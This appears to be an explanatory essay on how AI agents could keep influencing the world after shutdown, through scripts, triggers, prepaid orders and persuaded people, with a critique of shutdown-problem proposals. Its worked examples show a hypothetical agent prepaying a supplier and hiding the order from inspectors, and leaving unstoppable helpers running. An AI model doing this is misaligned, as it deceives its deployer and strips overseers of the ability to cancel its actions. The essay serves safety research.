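# How AI agents could keep influencing the world after shutdown without copying themselves

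## What does it mean for an agent to have influence after it is shut down?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. Suppose a company tries using one to handle its customer correspondence. The agent writes a short script that emails every address on a list, and schedules it to run on a server at seven every morning. When the company later ends the trial, it stops the agent, deletes the agent's memory and starts no other instance. The emails still go out at seven the next morning, and they will continue until somebody deletes the scheduled job, the server bill goes unpaid or the email provider closes the account.

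*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes how an agent may affect other programs after its run has ended. The agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a later action or launched a program that runs on its own. Instructions it saved or settings it changed may also have later effects. Lu writes about tests of AI systems, where the evaluators control most of the machines involved. Outside such tests, an agent with an email account and a payment account can also leave behind people who agree with it, people it has paid and contracts that bind others.

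People have long used wills, endowments and charitable foundations to influence the world after they die. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, says that an agent that hands its goals to a successor resembles a founder who sets up an organisation and hopes it will keep to its purpose.

### What stops and what stays

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model; the harness, the software that supplies the model with context, carries out its tool calls and handles its credentials; the environment it acts in; and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. The last of these is the deployer, who runs the agent and for whom it acts. When the company in the example shuts down its agent, the model and the harness stop working,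 but the environment remains, with every change the agent made to it.

An agent is shut down when someone stops it and it takes no further actions. Theoretical work usually pictures shutdown as a button that deactivates the agent, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) does. Legal texts are vaguer. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements to be able to stop a system in only seven. The European Union's AI Act calls for human overseers to be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". S.B. 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" that covered the training run, the model and all derivatives of the model under the developer's control. That definition would not cover a script that an agent had set up to send emails. Perez observes that successfully stopping a system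 does not in itself undo what it has already done.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests a rival definition of shutdown. It points out that tests of whether AI systems resist shutdown leave it unclear whether the model, one instance of it, or a single conversation is supposed to survive. It proposes a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, and suggests that survival should mean the survival of that company. On this account, no shutdown has taken place if one instance stops while the company keeps its property and commitments. The definition is precise, but it treats the agent and what it leaves behind as one thing, and we need to distinguish them to ask how one affects the other.

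Asking the model does not help either. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports on variants of language models trained to hold different views of what they are. Some learned to identify with their weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model) alone, and others learned to count their tools, access and memory as part of themselves too. The second group rejected the deletion of their weights in 19 to 70 per cent of responses, which was less often than the first group in four of the five models tested. What a model treats as its own end therefore depends on its training, so a usable definition has to be based on what is running.

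A lasting arrangement is anything an agent sets up before shutdown that keeps producing effects the agent favoured, without a copy of the agent running. The carrier is the person, institution or program that carries out the arrangement after the shutdown. Upkeep is the money, attention or maintenance the arrangement needs. In the example, the script and its scheduler entry are the arrangement, the server's scheduling software is the carrier, and the upkeep is paying a monthly bill and keeping an email account valid. An agent "favoured" an effect if its behaviour aimed at that effect, whether or not a language model can want anything.

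### Five kinds of carrier

The routes differ mainly in who or what does the work once the agent has gone.

Persuaded people act because they share the agent's aim. They don't need to be paid and can adapt to events, but they can also lose interest or change the aim in ways the agent never intended.

People whom an agent pays usually stop working for it when the money runs out, but some may have other reasons to continue. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) imagines a hobby club that an agent has founded and subsidises, whose members enjoy building petrol engines that then go into the agent's cars. If someone presses the agent's stop button, the agent will probably end the subsidy. Holtman asks whether it may also disband the club, and whether it would have to prevent the members from starting another with their own money. These questions are hard because by then the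 club belongs to its members as much as to the agent. Holtman suggests property rights as a possible boundary, so that "stop" would apply to the parts of the world the agent owns.

Legal arrangements such as contracts, companies and trusts oblige people to act even if they never dealt with the agent. The agent's influence continues through trustees, directors and banks, and through the courts that enforce their obligations.

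Triggers are programs that do nothing until a condition is met, such as a date arriving, a payment coming in, or an expected signal stopping. A trigger that responds to a missing signal is called a dead-man switch. Lu's example is a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from an agent, so shutting down the agent starts the task. Overseers can use the same mechanism to stop an agent. Holtman describes a stop button where the agent may pursue its normal goal only while a remote centre keeps sending signed permission, so the centre stops the agent by withholding those messages.

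Running infrastructure and code, such as servers or a job that sends emails every morning, keep working continuously or on a schedule, whatever happens elsewhere. Holtman simulated a simple factory in which an agent could build a second assembly line controlled by a sub-agent, a subordinate system that the agent creates. One version of the sub-agent obeyed a stop signal, while the other could not process such signals and went on building petrol cars. Both versions cost the same, and one design of main agent, which Holtman had built to accept correction, was indifferent between them until Holtman added a penalty that gave it a reason to avoid the unstoppable line.

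Real arrangements will often use several carriers at once, as when a company pays people, or a trigger releases funds to a trust.

### The border with copying

A copy of an agent is another running instance of the same model or, more strictly, of the same model with the same memory and instructions. The strict sense is usually the more useful one here, because many instances of a commercial model run at once for unrelated users, and a stopped agent does not continue just because those instances are running.

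Copying is a separate subject because it changes what has to be shut down. *Artificial Id* (2026) points out that when an agent replicates, stopping one instance may not stop the persistent process, just as a distributed computer system can continue without any particular machine. A copy can also notice that its plan has failed and make a new one, which the email script cannot do. People and institutions can, but they use their own judgement.

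Some scheduled jobs continue the agent's own activity, while others are lasting arrangements it leaves behind. In one set-up of *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that work over weeks, an agent can create, change and delete its own timed triggers, each of which wakes the model for a limited session. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes a similar option for coding agents, in which the agent registers a recurring job that keeps running it on a fixed timetable. *Synergy* (2026), which presents a general-purpose agent, treats a scheduled task as another episode of the same agent's activity. This seems right for jobs that call the model again with the agent's memory and instructions, so stopping the agent but leaving such a job in place only interrupts it. A job that runs a fixed script without calling the model is a lasting arrangement.

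Arbel and colleagues compare a model's weights stored in a folder to DNA in a test tube, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them on hardware that someone pays for.

Leaving a note that a later agent reads can come close to copying. If the note records facts ("the supplier changed its prices in May"), it resembles any other document. If it sets out aims and next steps, and the later agent is an instance of the same model, then the later agent receives much of the old agent's memory and instructions and is close to being a copy. It still differs from a copy because it has its own deployer and task, and may disregard the note.

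The other is a personality file. Many agents get their character from short text files, which the harness feeds to a model each time it runs. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, one file holds the agent's role, style of behaviour and standing constraints, and another indexes what the agent has learned across sessions. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that such files take up about 50 kilobytes for agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, and that even with histories and to-do lists added, the total is unlikely to exceed a millionth of the size of a large model's weights. An agent that could not smuggle out its weights could therefore still send its personality file almost anywhere.

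By the definition above, running the file on the same model produces a copy, but running it on a different model does not, though some would say that the agent has then merely moved. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, hold that the lasting agent consists of its identity, memory, code and prompts, and that the model is replaceable. On their view, an authorised change of model is migration, and running the same saved state in two places at once is replication. They moved a working agent from one company's model to another's, and its identity, memory and task records survived intact. They add that this does not show that the agent behaves the same way afterwards. Whether its goals persist depends on that behaviour. A personality file in a new model is best regarded as a successor. It is less than a copy, but closer to one than any script is, because it can make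 new plans. When the file spreads only because people choose to load it, the agent's influence starts with persuasion and results in something close to a copy.

### Effects that last, and whose ends they serve

Discussions of an agent's influence after shutdown can easily conflate effects that merely last, arrangements the deployer asked for, and arrangements the agent made for its own purposes.

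Many external effects last without a carrier to sustain them, so there is nothing left to switch off. For example, a deleted archive stays deleted, and a sent message cannot be recalled. Such effects may do great harm, but Lu notes that shutdown cannot necessarily undo them.

The morning emails do have a carrier, but how to interpret them depends on why the agent set up the job that sends them. If the company asked for a daily bulletin, the job is working as intended and someone forgot to cancel it. If the emails urge customers to support a cause that the agent took up by itself, the agent has used the company's server for its own ends. The agent may also have set up the job to test something and never removed it. That would be an unrequested side effect, meaning a change that the task did not call for and the deployer did not authorise. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes tests in which agents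 responded to routine requests by creating background scripts with no stopping condition. An unrequested job is weak evidence that the agent had an aim of its own. The job's content, the agent's instructions and any attempt to hide the job are better evidence of what it was trying to do.

### How much durability is worth

An agent that wanted its goals to outlast it would have to weigh how easy an arrangement is to set up against how long it is likely to last. It could start by comparing the expected total benefit of each arrangement. Suppose an arrangement yields a benefit b at the end of each month in which it still works, and survives each month with probability s. The chance that it survives k months in a row is sᵏ, so the expected total benefit is b(s + s² + s³ + …) = b·s/(1−s).

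| Monthly survival (s) | Expected total, upkeep secure | Expected total, money for 12 months | Months until half of such arrangements have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1b | 1b | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9b | about 6.5b | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 99b | about 11b | about 69 |

These figures do not describe any real arrangement, but they show why durability matters more than a low set-up cost. An arrangement that costs nothing but has only an even chance of lasting each month is worth 1b. One with s = 0.9 is worth more than that even if it costs 7b to set up. The need for upkeep limits this advantage. If the money for upkeep lasts only a year, raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than 5b, instead of the 90b it would add without that limit.

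An arrangement that needs several carriers has a lower s, because it fails when any one of them fails. If it needs three carriers, each with a monthly survival of 0.99, its combined monthly survival is about 0.97 and its expected total is about 33b. Inspection also lowers s. A monthly check with a one-in-ten chance of finding and removing an arrangement would cut the expected total from 99b to about 8b.

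The formula assumes that s stays constant, which it rarely will. A forgotten job may become more likely to survive once the staff who might have noticed it have left, and less likely as passwords expire and software ages. Using an average value of s also understates the expected total. If an arrangement is equally likely to have s = 0.5 or s = 0.99, its expected total is 50b, but putting the average of the two values into the formula gives only about 3b. A few long-lived arrangements can therefore account for most of the influence that agents leave behind, even if the typical one fails within a month or two.

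The questions for each route are therefore what an agent must do to set it up, what keeps it going, and who could notice it and stop it. The morning emails take a few minutes to set up and continue as long as the server is paid for and the account works. Any administrator who reads the list of scheduled jobs could notice and stop them. For other routes, it is harder to say who could do this. Perez finds that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop the whole. A trustee or a convinced supporter does not answer to any of the three.

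## Why might an agent that accepts shutdown still arrange for its goals to outlast it?

Researchers studying shutdown have mostly asked whether an agent would try to stop people from switching it off. An agent that never tries this can still have a reason to arrange for work toward its goal to continue after shutdown. Suppose its goal is for there to be many paperclips, the field's standard example of a pointless goal. Paperclips from a supplier that arrive a week after the agent is shut down would serve that goal about as well as ones the agent made itself beforehand.

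### The argument that most goals favour staying on

The classic argument for expecting agents to resist shutdown rests on what Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims help with many different final goals in many situations. Staying in operation is one such aim, since an agent that has stopped can do nothing more to make paperclips or cure a disease. Agents with very different goals are therefore likely to try to avoid shutdown.

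In this argument, staying on is a means to something else, so the same reasoning applies to arrangements that outlast the agent. If running is useful to an agent only because of what it brings about, a prepaid supplier or a scheduled program that brings about the same thing is useful for the same reason. An agent that expects shutdown and cannot or will not prevent it has only such arrangements for pursuing its goals after shutdown.

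David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the classic argument needs more premises than its defenders have supplied. An agent may have several final goals, including respect for what people want, and a step that serves one goal can defeat another. We cannot tell whether such an agent would protect itself without knowing its goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad adds that anyone who uses the argument to predict an existential catastrophe must show that agents would avoid shutdown even when their own actions were leading to one. He notes that a catastrophe would set back many of the goals an agent might have.

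The point about mixed goals applies fully to lasting arrangements, because an agent that cares enough about its deployer's wishes will not leave behind an order the deployer would object to. The point about catastrophe is less reassuring here. An unwanted order or email job usually does modest harm, so an agent could leave one without endangering anything else it values.

Several researchers have tried to formalise the classic argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued that an agent will tend to avoid shutdown because most rearrangements of its values would lead it to do so. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad objects that we can learn little from such a result about how any particular agent will behave. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, which leaves its values in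 unfamiliar situations entirely open. Thorstad replies that current models generalise from what they have learned. A model trained to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably not take an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one.

Thornley proves a third result in *The Shutdown Problem*, which is about how to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The theorem applies to an agent that can leave the button alone, press it, or stop others from pressing it. If the agent meets some standard conditions for consistent choice and doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake, it will reliably prevent the press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on to what it expects if it shuts down.

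Thorstad objects that this describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but also prefers to drop it when told to. A request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on may do harm. It also turns any later interference into disobedience, which an agent that respects human preferences would want to avoid.

This is a good reply for agents that have some such respect, but it is weaker for lasting arrangements, because an agent may make them before it is asked to shut down. An agent that places an order on Monday and receives the shutdown request on Friday would have to cancel the order before it stops. It may not have time, or it may take the request to cover only its own activity.

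### POST and Neutrality

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a way to make agents accept shutdown even if their goals are wrong. In the January 2026 version, he argues that an agent whose preferences follow a certain simple pattern will almost never resist shutdown.

A trajectory is the sequence of an agent's states and actions up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley writes ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ for a trajectory of length 2 in which the agent makes five paperclips, then four, and then stops. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent may prefer ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ to ⟨3, 4, shutdown⟩, but it has no preference between either of these and a trajectory of a different length, whether that is ⟨5, shutdown⟩ or one that goes on for years and yields millions of paperclips.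 Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

Thornley argues that a POST agent need not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between one definite length and another. It can't be certain when shutdown will come, and it has reason to give every possible length some probability, since no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. Resisting and allowing shutdown therefore lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities. Thornley calls such options same-length lotteries. An agent that satisfies POST and three further conditions, which Thornley expects competent agents to meet, has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

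If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose a customer's flavour, a customer with no preference among the flavours will not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel, because there is no reason to pay for a better chance of something they don't prefer. A POST agent has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, so by the same reasoning it will not give up anything to make a longer run more likely.

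This property is called Neutrality. Suppose options X and Y allow the same possible lengths. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y at every length, and more at some length, it chooses X regardless of how likely each option makes each length.

In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip in the first step, then stops with probability 0.9 or continues and makes two more with probability 0.1. If it resists, it makes none in the first step, then stops with probability 0.1 or continues and makes two with probability 0.9. An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist, because resisting yields 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. If shutdown follows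 the first step, allowing it gives one paperclip and resisting gives none. If shutdown follows the second step, allowing it gives three and resisting gives two. The neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so gives more paperclips in both cases.

Thornley holds that neutral agents will hardly ever resist shutdown, because resisting nearly always uses some resource, if only time or computing power. But an agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. It might also treat having resisted and survived as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips in a run of that length. To guard against accidents like the factory, Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut an agent down. He expects agents in the second case to put very little into resisting.

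Neutrality does not settle choices where the better option depends on when shutdown comes. For example, an agent might take $1 for its user now, or forgo it to earn $3 in the next step if it is still running. Thornley derives an extended condition, Neutrality+, for such cases. An agent that satisfies it adds up an option's value at each possible shutdown time and ignores how its choice affects the probabilities of those times. Training can fix how much each time counts, so that agents make sensible long-term investments. Thornley compares a neutral agent to a person who is certain that they cannot alter their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would not pay for a bodyguard, but might well write a will.

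There is some evidence that training can produce these preferences. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. They trained agents in small grid puzzles, where an agent moves between squares collecting coins and can press a button to extend the game. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed. The team's summary of the paper also reports that, in tests unlike the training, these agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down. Coins in the puzzles count only while the game lasts, so an agent there cannot advance its goal after the game ends.

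Thorstad thinks POST sacrifices too much performance. In one of his grid examples, pressing a button extends a two-step game to five steps. A POST agent sometimes plays the short game, however many coins the long one offers. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because, whether or not one goes to jail, one would rather have kept the money. Thornley anticipates a version of this objection and replies that the analogy fails because the taxpayer prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas a POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one. This reply shows that the agent is consistent, but a deployer who wanted the longer run still loses out.

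### An order that arrives after shutdown

Neutrality stops an agent from making sacrifices to run longer, but not from making sacrifices for results that arrive after shutdown. The following example, which is not Thornley's, shows the difference.

An agent that values paperclips will run for either one step or two, and in the first step it chooses between two options, Work and Arrange. If it chooses Work, it makes two paperclips in each step it runs. If it chooses Arrange, it makes one fewer in the first step and uses the savings to prepay a supplier to deliver three more after shutdown. Neither choice affects when shutdown comes.

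If shutdown follows the first step, Work yields 2 paperclips, while Arrange yields 1 before shutdown and 3 after it, for a total of 4. If shutdown follows the second step, Work yields 2 + 2 = 4 and Arrange yields 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Arrange is better at both lengths, so a neutral agent chooses it. The agent never resists shutdown, and this result doesn't require Neutrality+ or any estimate of how likely each length is.

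Suppose the agent gives up c paperclips to place an order for r paperclips, and the order has a probability d of being carried out. Arrange then changes the expected total by d × r − c at every length. If the agent gives up one paperclip to order three, Arrange raises the expected total as long as the chance of delivery is above one in three.

The agent would choose Arrange even if the order made early shutdown much more likely. Thornley describes a neutral agent that can either earn $1 for its user legally, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at the next step, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance. If it is still running after that, it earns a further $100 either way. The agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not it is shut down at the next step. Similarly, a deployer could not deter a neutral agent by threatening to switch off any agent caught placing orders.

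Thornley calls such recklessness tolerable because people can shut the agent down and retrain it, for example to avoid illegal acts. This is a reasonable answer to a single theft but a weaker one to a lasting arrangement, because retraining changes what the next version of the agent does without cancelling an order the last version placed. That order remains in force until somebody cancels it, and people won't retrain the agent in response to an order they haven't found.

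The example assumes that the agent values what the order will produce after the trajectory ends. Thornley's paper allows this but doesn't require it. Its lists of paperclips stop at shutdown, so an agent whose preferences depended only on those lists would count 1 and 3 for Arrange and 2 and 4 for Work, and would choose Work. But Thornley also describes agents that rank trajectories of equal length by the bank balance each one "results in", and a payment that arrives the day after shutdown could raise that balance. POST is compatible with both kinds of goal because it restricts preferences between trajectories of different lengths but permits almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length. Thornley counts this flexibility among its advantages.

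Training may well favour goals that extend past shutdown, because deployers usually want results whenever they arrive. A company that sells paperclips, for example, has no reason to value paperclips made before it shuts down its agent more than those made after. We would need evidence beyond this example to know whether current agents have lasting goals at all.

### New agents and the robot

Thornley does discuss one kind of thing an agent might leave running, namely other agents. A paperclip agent might build helpers simply to make more paperclips, and the helpers might resist shutdown even though their maker does not. Thornley replies that the easiest way to make a capable agent is to copy an existing one, and that a faithful copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make an equally capable helper that is not neutral, the agent would have to change the helper's parameters, probably by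 training it. The agent would then face its own alignment problem, since the helper might not do what the agent wanted. Thornley adds that it would be easier for people to watch for agents making altered agents than for every possible form of resistance to shutdown.

These replies are somewhat convincing for new AI agents built from scratch, but less so for the carriers that an agent can already use. Suppliers, paid contractors and scheduled scripts need no training and have no parameters for the agent to alter. An agent may also be able to hand its work to another developer's model, which is already trained and hasn't been made neutral. Even a faithful copy would be neutral only about how long it runs, so if it shared the original's preference for paperclips, it too would choose Arrange.

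Of Thornley's cases, the closest to a lasting arrangement is one where an agent builds a robot in advance to resist shutdown on the agent's behalf. This case illustrates what Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) called "managing the news", where an agent commits beforehand to act one way if it learns something good and another way if it learns something bad.

In this case, an agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps, and a coin toss affects whether it runs for a third. If the coin lands one way, which has probability 0.5, the agent runs for a third step and earns nothing in it. If it lands the other way, the agent will probably stop before the third step, but it would earn $3 if it continued. The overall probability is 0.4 that the coin lands this second way and the agent stops, and 0.1 that it lands this way and the agent continues. An agent that resists shutdown when the coin lands the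 second way would swap these probabilities, to 0.1 for stopping and 0.4 for continuing.

If shutdown comes after the second step, the agent has earned $2 with or without the robot. If it comes after the third, the agent's average earnings depend on the robot. Without it, there is a 0.5 probability that the agent reaches that point with $2 and a 0.1 probability that it does so with $5, an average of $2.50 across those cases. With the robot, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and the average is about $3.33. A neutral agent compares averages only among runs of the same length, so it builds the robot if building it costs nothing. The robot raises the average by making the $5 outcome a larger share of the longer runs, without improving any single outcome.

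Thornley gives several reasons not to worry much. The agent has to bind itself before it sees how the coin lands, because afterwards it would no longer be willing to spend resources on resistance. Building a robot also uses resources. At a cost of $1, the totals with the robot fall to $1 and about $2.33, both lower than without it, so the agent doesn't build it. (If both lengths carry equal weight, the robot is worth building at any cost below about 42 cents.) An agent that could bind itself with few resources would mostly commit to shutting down at once unless it received the very best news, which would do little harm.

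Most of these replies do not apply to the prepaid order. The order does not depend on new information, so the agent does not have to commit itself to a course it would later regret. Its cost is already included in the totals. And since the order does nothing to keep the agent running, the theorem about resistance does not cover it.

### When hiding pays

Thornley has one more reply, which looks as if it should cover lasting arrangements too. Neutral agents will do things in the cheapest way available, which is usually the most visible. Suppose the agent can build its robot secretly for $1, with a 1 per cent chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99 per cent chance. It will build openly, because that saves 50 cents however long it runs before shutdown, provided it has time to do any work, and it disregards the greater risk of shutdown. Overseers can then see the robot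 and switch the agent off.

An overseer who discovers a prepaid order for paperclips can shut the agent down sooner and cancel the order. Earlier shutdown doesn't deter a neutral agent, so the agent won't use resources to avoid it. But it will use resources to avoid cancellation, because that would reduce the number of paperclips however long the agent runs.

In the earlier example, if an order left in the open has a 0.8 chance of being removed, the expected delivery falls to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 paperclips. Arranging openly then yields 1.6 or 3.6 paperclips, which is worse than Work. If the agent gives up another half a paperclip to hide the order, the chance of removal falls to 0.2. The expected delivery rises to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the totals become 2.9 and 4.9.

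| Choice | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 | 4 |
| Arrange, delivery certain | 4 | 6 |
| Arrange openly, 0.8 chance of removal | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Arrange and hide, 0.2 chance of removal | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Hiding is the best choice at both lengths once removal becomes a risk. It would remain the best choice as long as hiding lost the agent no more than 1.4 paperclips. If hiding lost it half a paperclip, inspectors would have to find more than half of the hidden orders to make Work the better choice again. Inspecting only obvious places could make matters worse, because it removes the open arrangements and gives the agent a reason to hide the rest.

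Penalties can also encourage concealment. To deter resistance to shutdown, Thornley suggests that people could pledge to frustrate the interests of agents they notice resisting, for instance by refusing to trade with them. A similar pledge against lasting arrangements would make the ones people noticed less valuable to the agent, giving it more reason to hide them. A deterrent that applies whether or not anyone notices, such as a trained aversion to leaving things behind, does not have this effect.

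Thornley's theorem concerns resistance to shutdown, and it holds throughout the example. The figures show only that we cannot infer from an agent's openness about resisting shutdown whether it will be open about other things.

### Goals that stop at shutdown

The most direct remedy is to give agents goals that count only effects before shutdown. Arrange would then yield 1 and 3, and a neutral agent would choose Work. The agent would have no reason to hide the order, because the order would be worthless to it.

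Making an agent indifferent to everything after its shutdown would also rule out much of what people want agents to do. Someone who asks an agent in the evening to schedule an email for the next morning wants the email to go out even if the agent stops overnight. Writing software, booking a venue and negotiating a supply contract are likewise useful mostly for what happens afterward. An indifferent agent would have no reason to do these things well unless it expected to be running when the results came in.

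An agent whose goal ends at shutdown would also have no reason to avoid damage that comes later. For example, it might be able to borrow material to make one extra paperclip now, even though this would destroy five after it stops. Borrowing would yield 3 and 5 paperclips, against 2 and 4 for Work, so a neutral agent would borrow. Such a goal would also give an agent without Neutrality a stronger reason to resist shutdown, because running for another step would be the only way to achieve anything more.

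A possible compromise is a goal with a fixed deadline, such as making a thousand paperclips before a certain year. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) discuss such goals in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, but in response to a different problem, which they call entrenchment. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips may never be quite certain that it has them, and so may keep using resources to make sure. They suggest that goals with a deadline may be especially resistant to entrenchment, though an agent unsure of the date might still carry on.

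Giving a goal a deadline limits how long a lasting arrangement is worth keeping, but it doesn't remove the reason to make one. If an agent shuts down in March and its goal ends in December, an arrangement could still serve that goal for nine months. Unlike a cut-off at shutdown, though, a deadline can be set to fit the task. The agent with the email to schedule could have a goal that ends the next day, which would allow the email and leave the agent no reason to set up anything longer. This works for tasks with a clear end, but much less well for open-ended ones, such as running a website.

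### Wider demands on corrigibility

Another remedy is to require more of an agent than accepting shutdown. Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for agents that let people correct them, and Thorstad lists their four requirements for such agents. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves.

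Soares and colleagues were also concerned about new agents that an agent might create. To meet the last demand, an agent would have to make sure that people could stop its helpers too. Neutrality does not require this, because it concerns only what an agent will give up to change its own running time. The difference matters because an agent in Holtman's simulated factory, though built to accept correction, was indifferent between a sub-agent that people could stop and one that they could not.

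What the demand covers depends on what counts as part of the system. A helper that the agent runs is clearly part of the system. A prepaid order with an outside supplier is part of it only on a generous reading. A human supporter is not, since people have no obligation to stop when someone switches off the agent that convinced them. For carriers outside the system, it would be more practical to require the agent to record what it has set up and leave its deployer able to cancel those arrangements.

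The ban on deception may do more to prevent such arrangements than the requirement about new agents, because it forbids the hidden order. Thorstad treats the ban as outside his subject, and Thornley's three-part version of the shutdown problem does not include it. In the table above, an agent that could only arrange openly would expect 1.6 and 3.6 paperclips, and would choose Work. An inspection that removes four in five open orders would then be enough to deter the agent, without changing what it values. However, it is difficult to train an agent to stay honest when concealment would serve its goals. POST cannot provide this honesty, because it does not restrict preferences between open and hidden actions of the same length.

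Researchers can also define safe shutdown in a way that rules out some of this behavior. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) includes the option of treating a shutdown state as safe only if the agent shuts down harmlessly. An agent that stops on request but leaves a harmful order running would not count as having shut down safely, though someone would have to know about the order to apply the standard.

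### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such an agent by putting obstacles between it and shutdown, then removing them once it had completed its tasks. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe, and the agent gains access to the button by doing what people ask. If the agent learns to hack, it will break into the safe and shut itself down before it uses the skill for anything else.

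An agent of this kind has no use for paperclips after it stops, so it would gain nothing from a prepaid order. The proposal therefore removes the motive in the Arrange example more thoroughly than POST does. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an extreme form of the proposal from earlier work by Martin and colleagues, in which every state except shutdown carries a negative reward. That agent stops as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

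Goldstein and Robinson distinguish permanent from temporary shutdown, and which one an agent wants affects what it might leave behind. An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences that would keep working while it was off, to stop people from disabling it for good, especially if it also had a secondary goal such as making paperclips. An agent that wanted permanent shutdown would have less reason to protect itself, but by the same logic it might want to leave something behind that prevented anyone from restarting it.

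Such an agent could also manipulate people into switching it off early. Goldstein and Robinson think designers could respond by changing its surroundings. For instance, misbehaviour could lead to a slow shutdown, in which the agent loses most of its computing power but doesn't quite stop. They expect designers to learn from failures, because an agent that gets around the obstacles shuts down, which gives people another chance.

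The helpers that a shutdown-seeking agent creates are a harder problem. If people promise to shut an agent down once it has made enough paperclips, it may create other agents to make them, and these may not seek shutdown themselves. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent would want safe helpers for the same reasons that people do, and that shutdown is a convenient goal to give them. This is plausible while the agent is running and a disobedient helper could get in its way. But it doesn't explain why the agent would care what its helpers do after it has stopped, or spend effort dismantling them. The agent might therefore leave helpers running even if it never intended them to last.

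Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents mainly during development. Developers could test their methods on these agents, then deploy agents with other final goals, such as producing paperclips. This would avoid deployed agents manipulating their users into switching them off. But the deployed agents would have the same reason as before to leave an order with a supplier.

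## Can an agent persuade people to carry on its goals?

An agent can leave behind unpaid supporters only if the people it persuades keep working for its aim after it has gone, without further prompting. Changing their minds is not enough, because someone may agree that trees need more protection but do nothing about it, or sign a petition and never think of it again.

Researchers have often measured whether persuasion changes people's opinions, less often whether it leads them to take a single action, and hardly ever whether they keep acting on their own. The evidence on continued action comes mostly from users who took up a chatbot's cause, and it is hard to tell whether the chatbot planned any of what they did.

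### Changing an opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

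The human persuaders were experienced debaters and canvassers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI systems were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

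| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. After their first attempt, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written, but they still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

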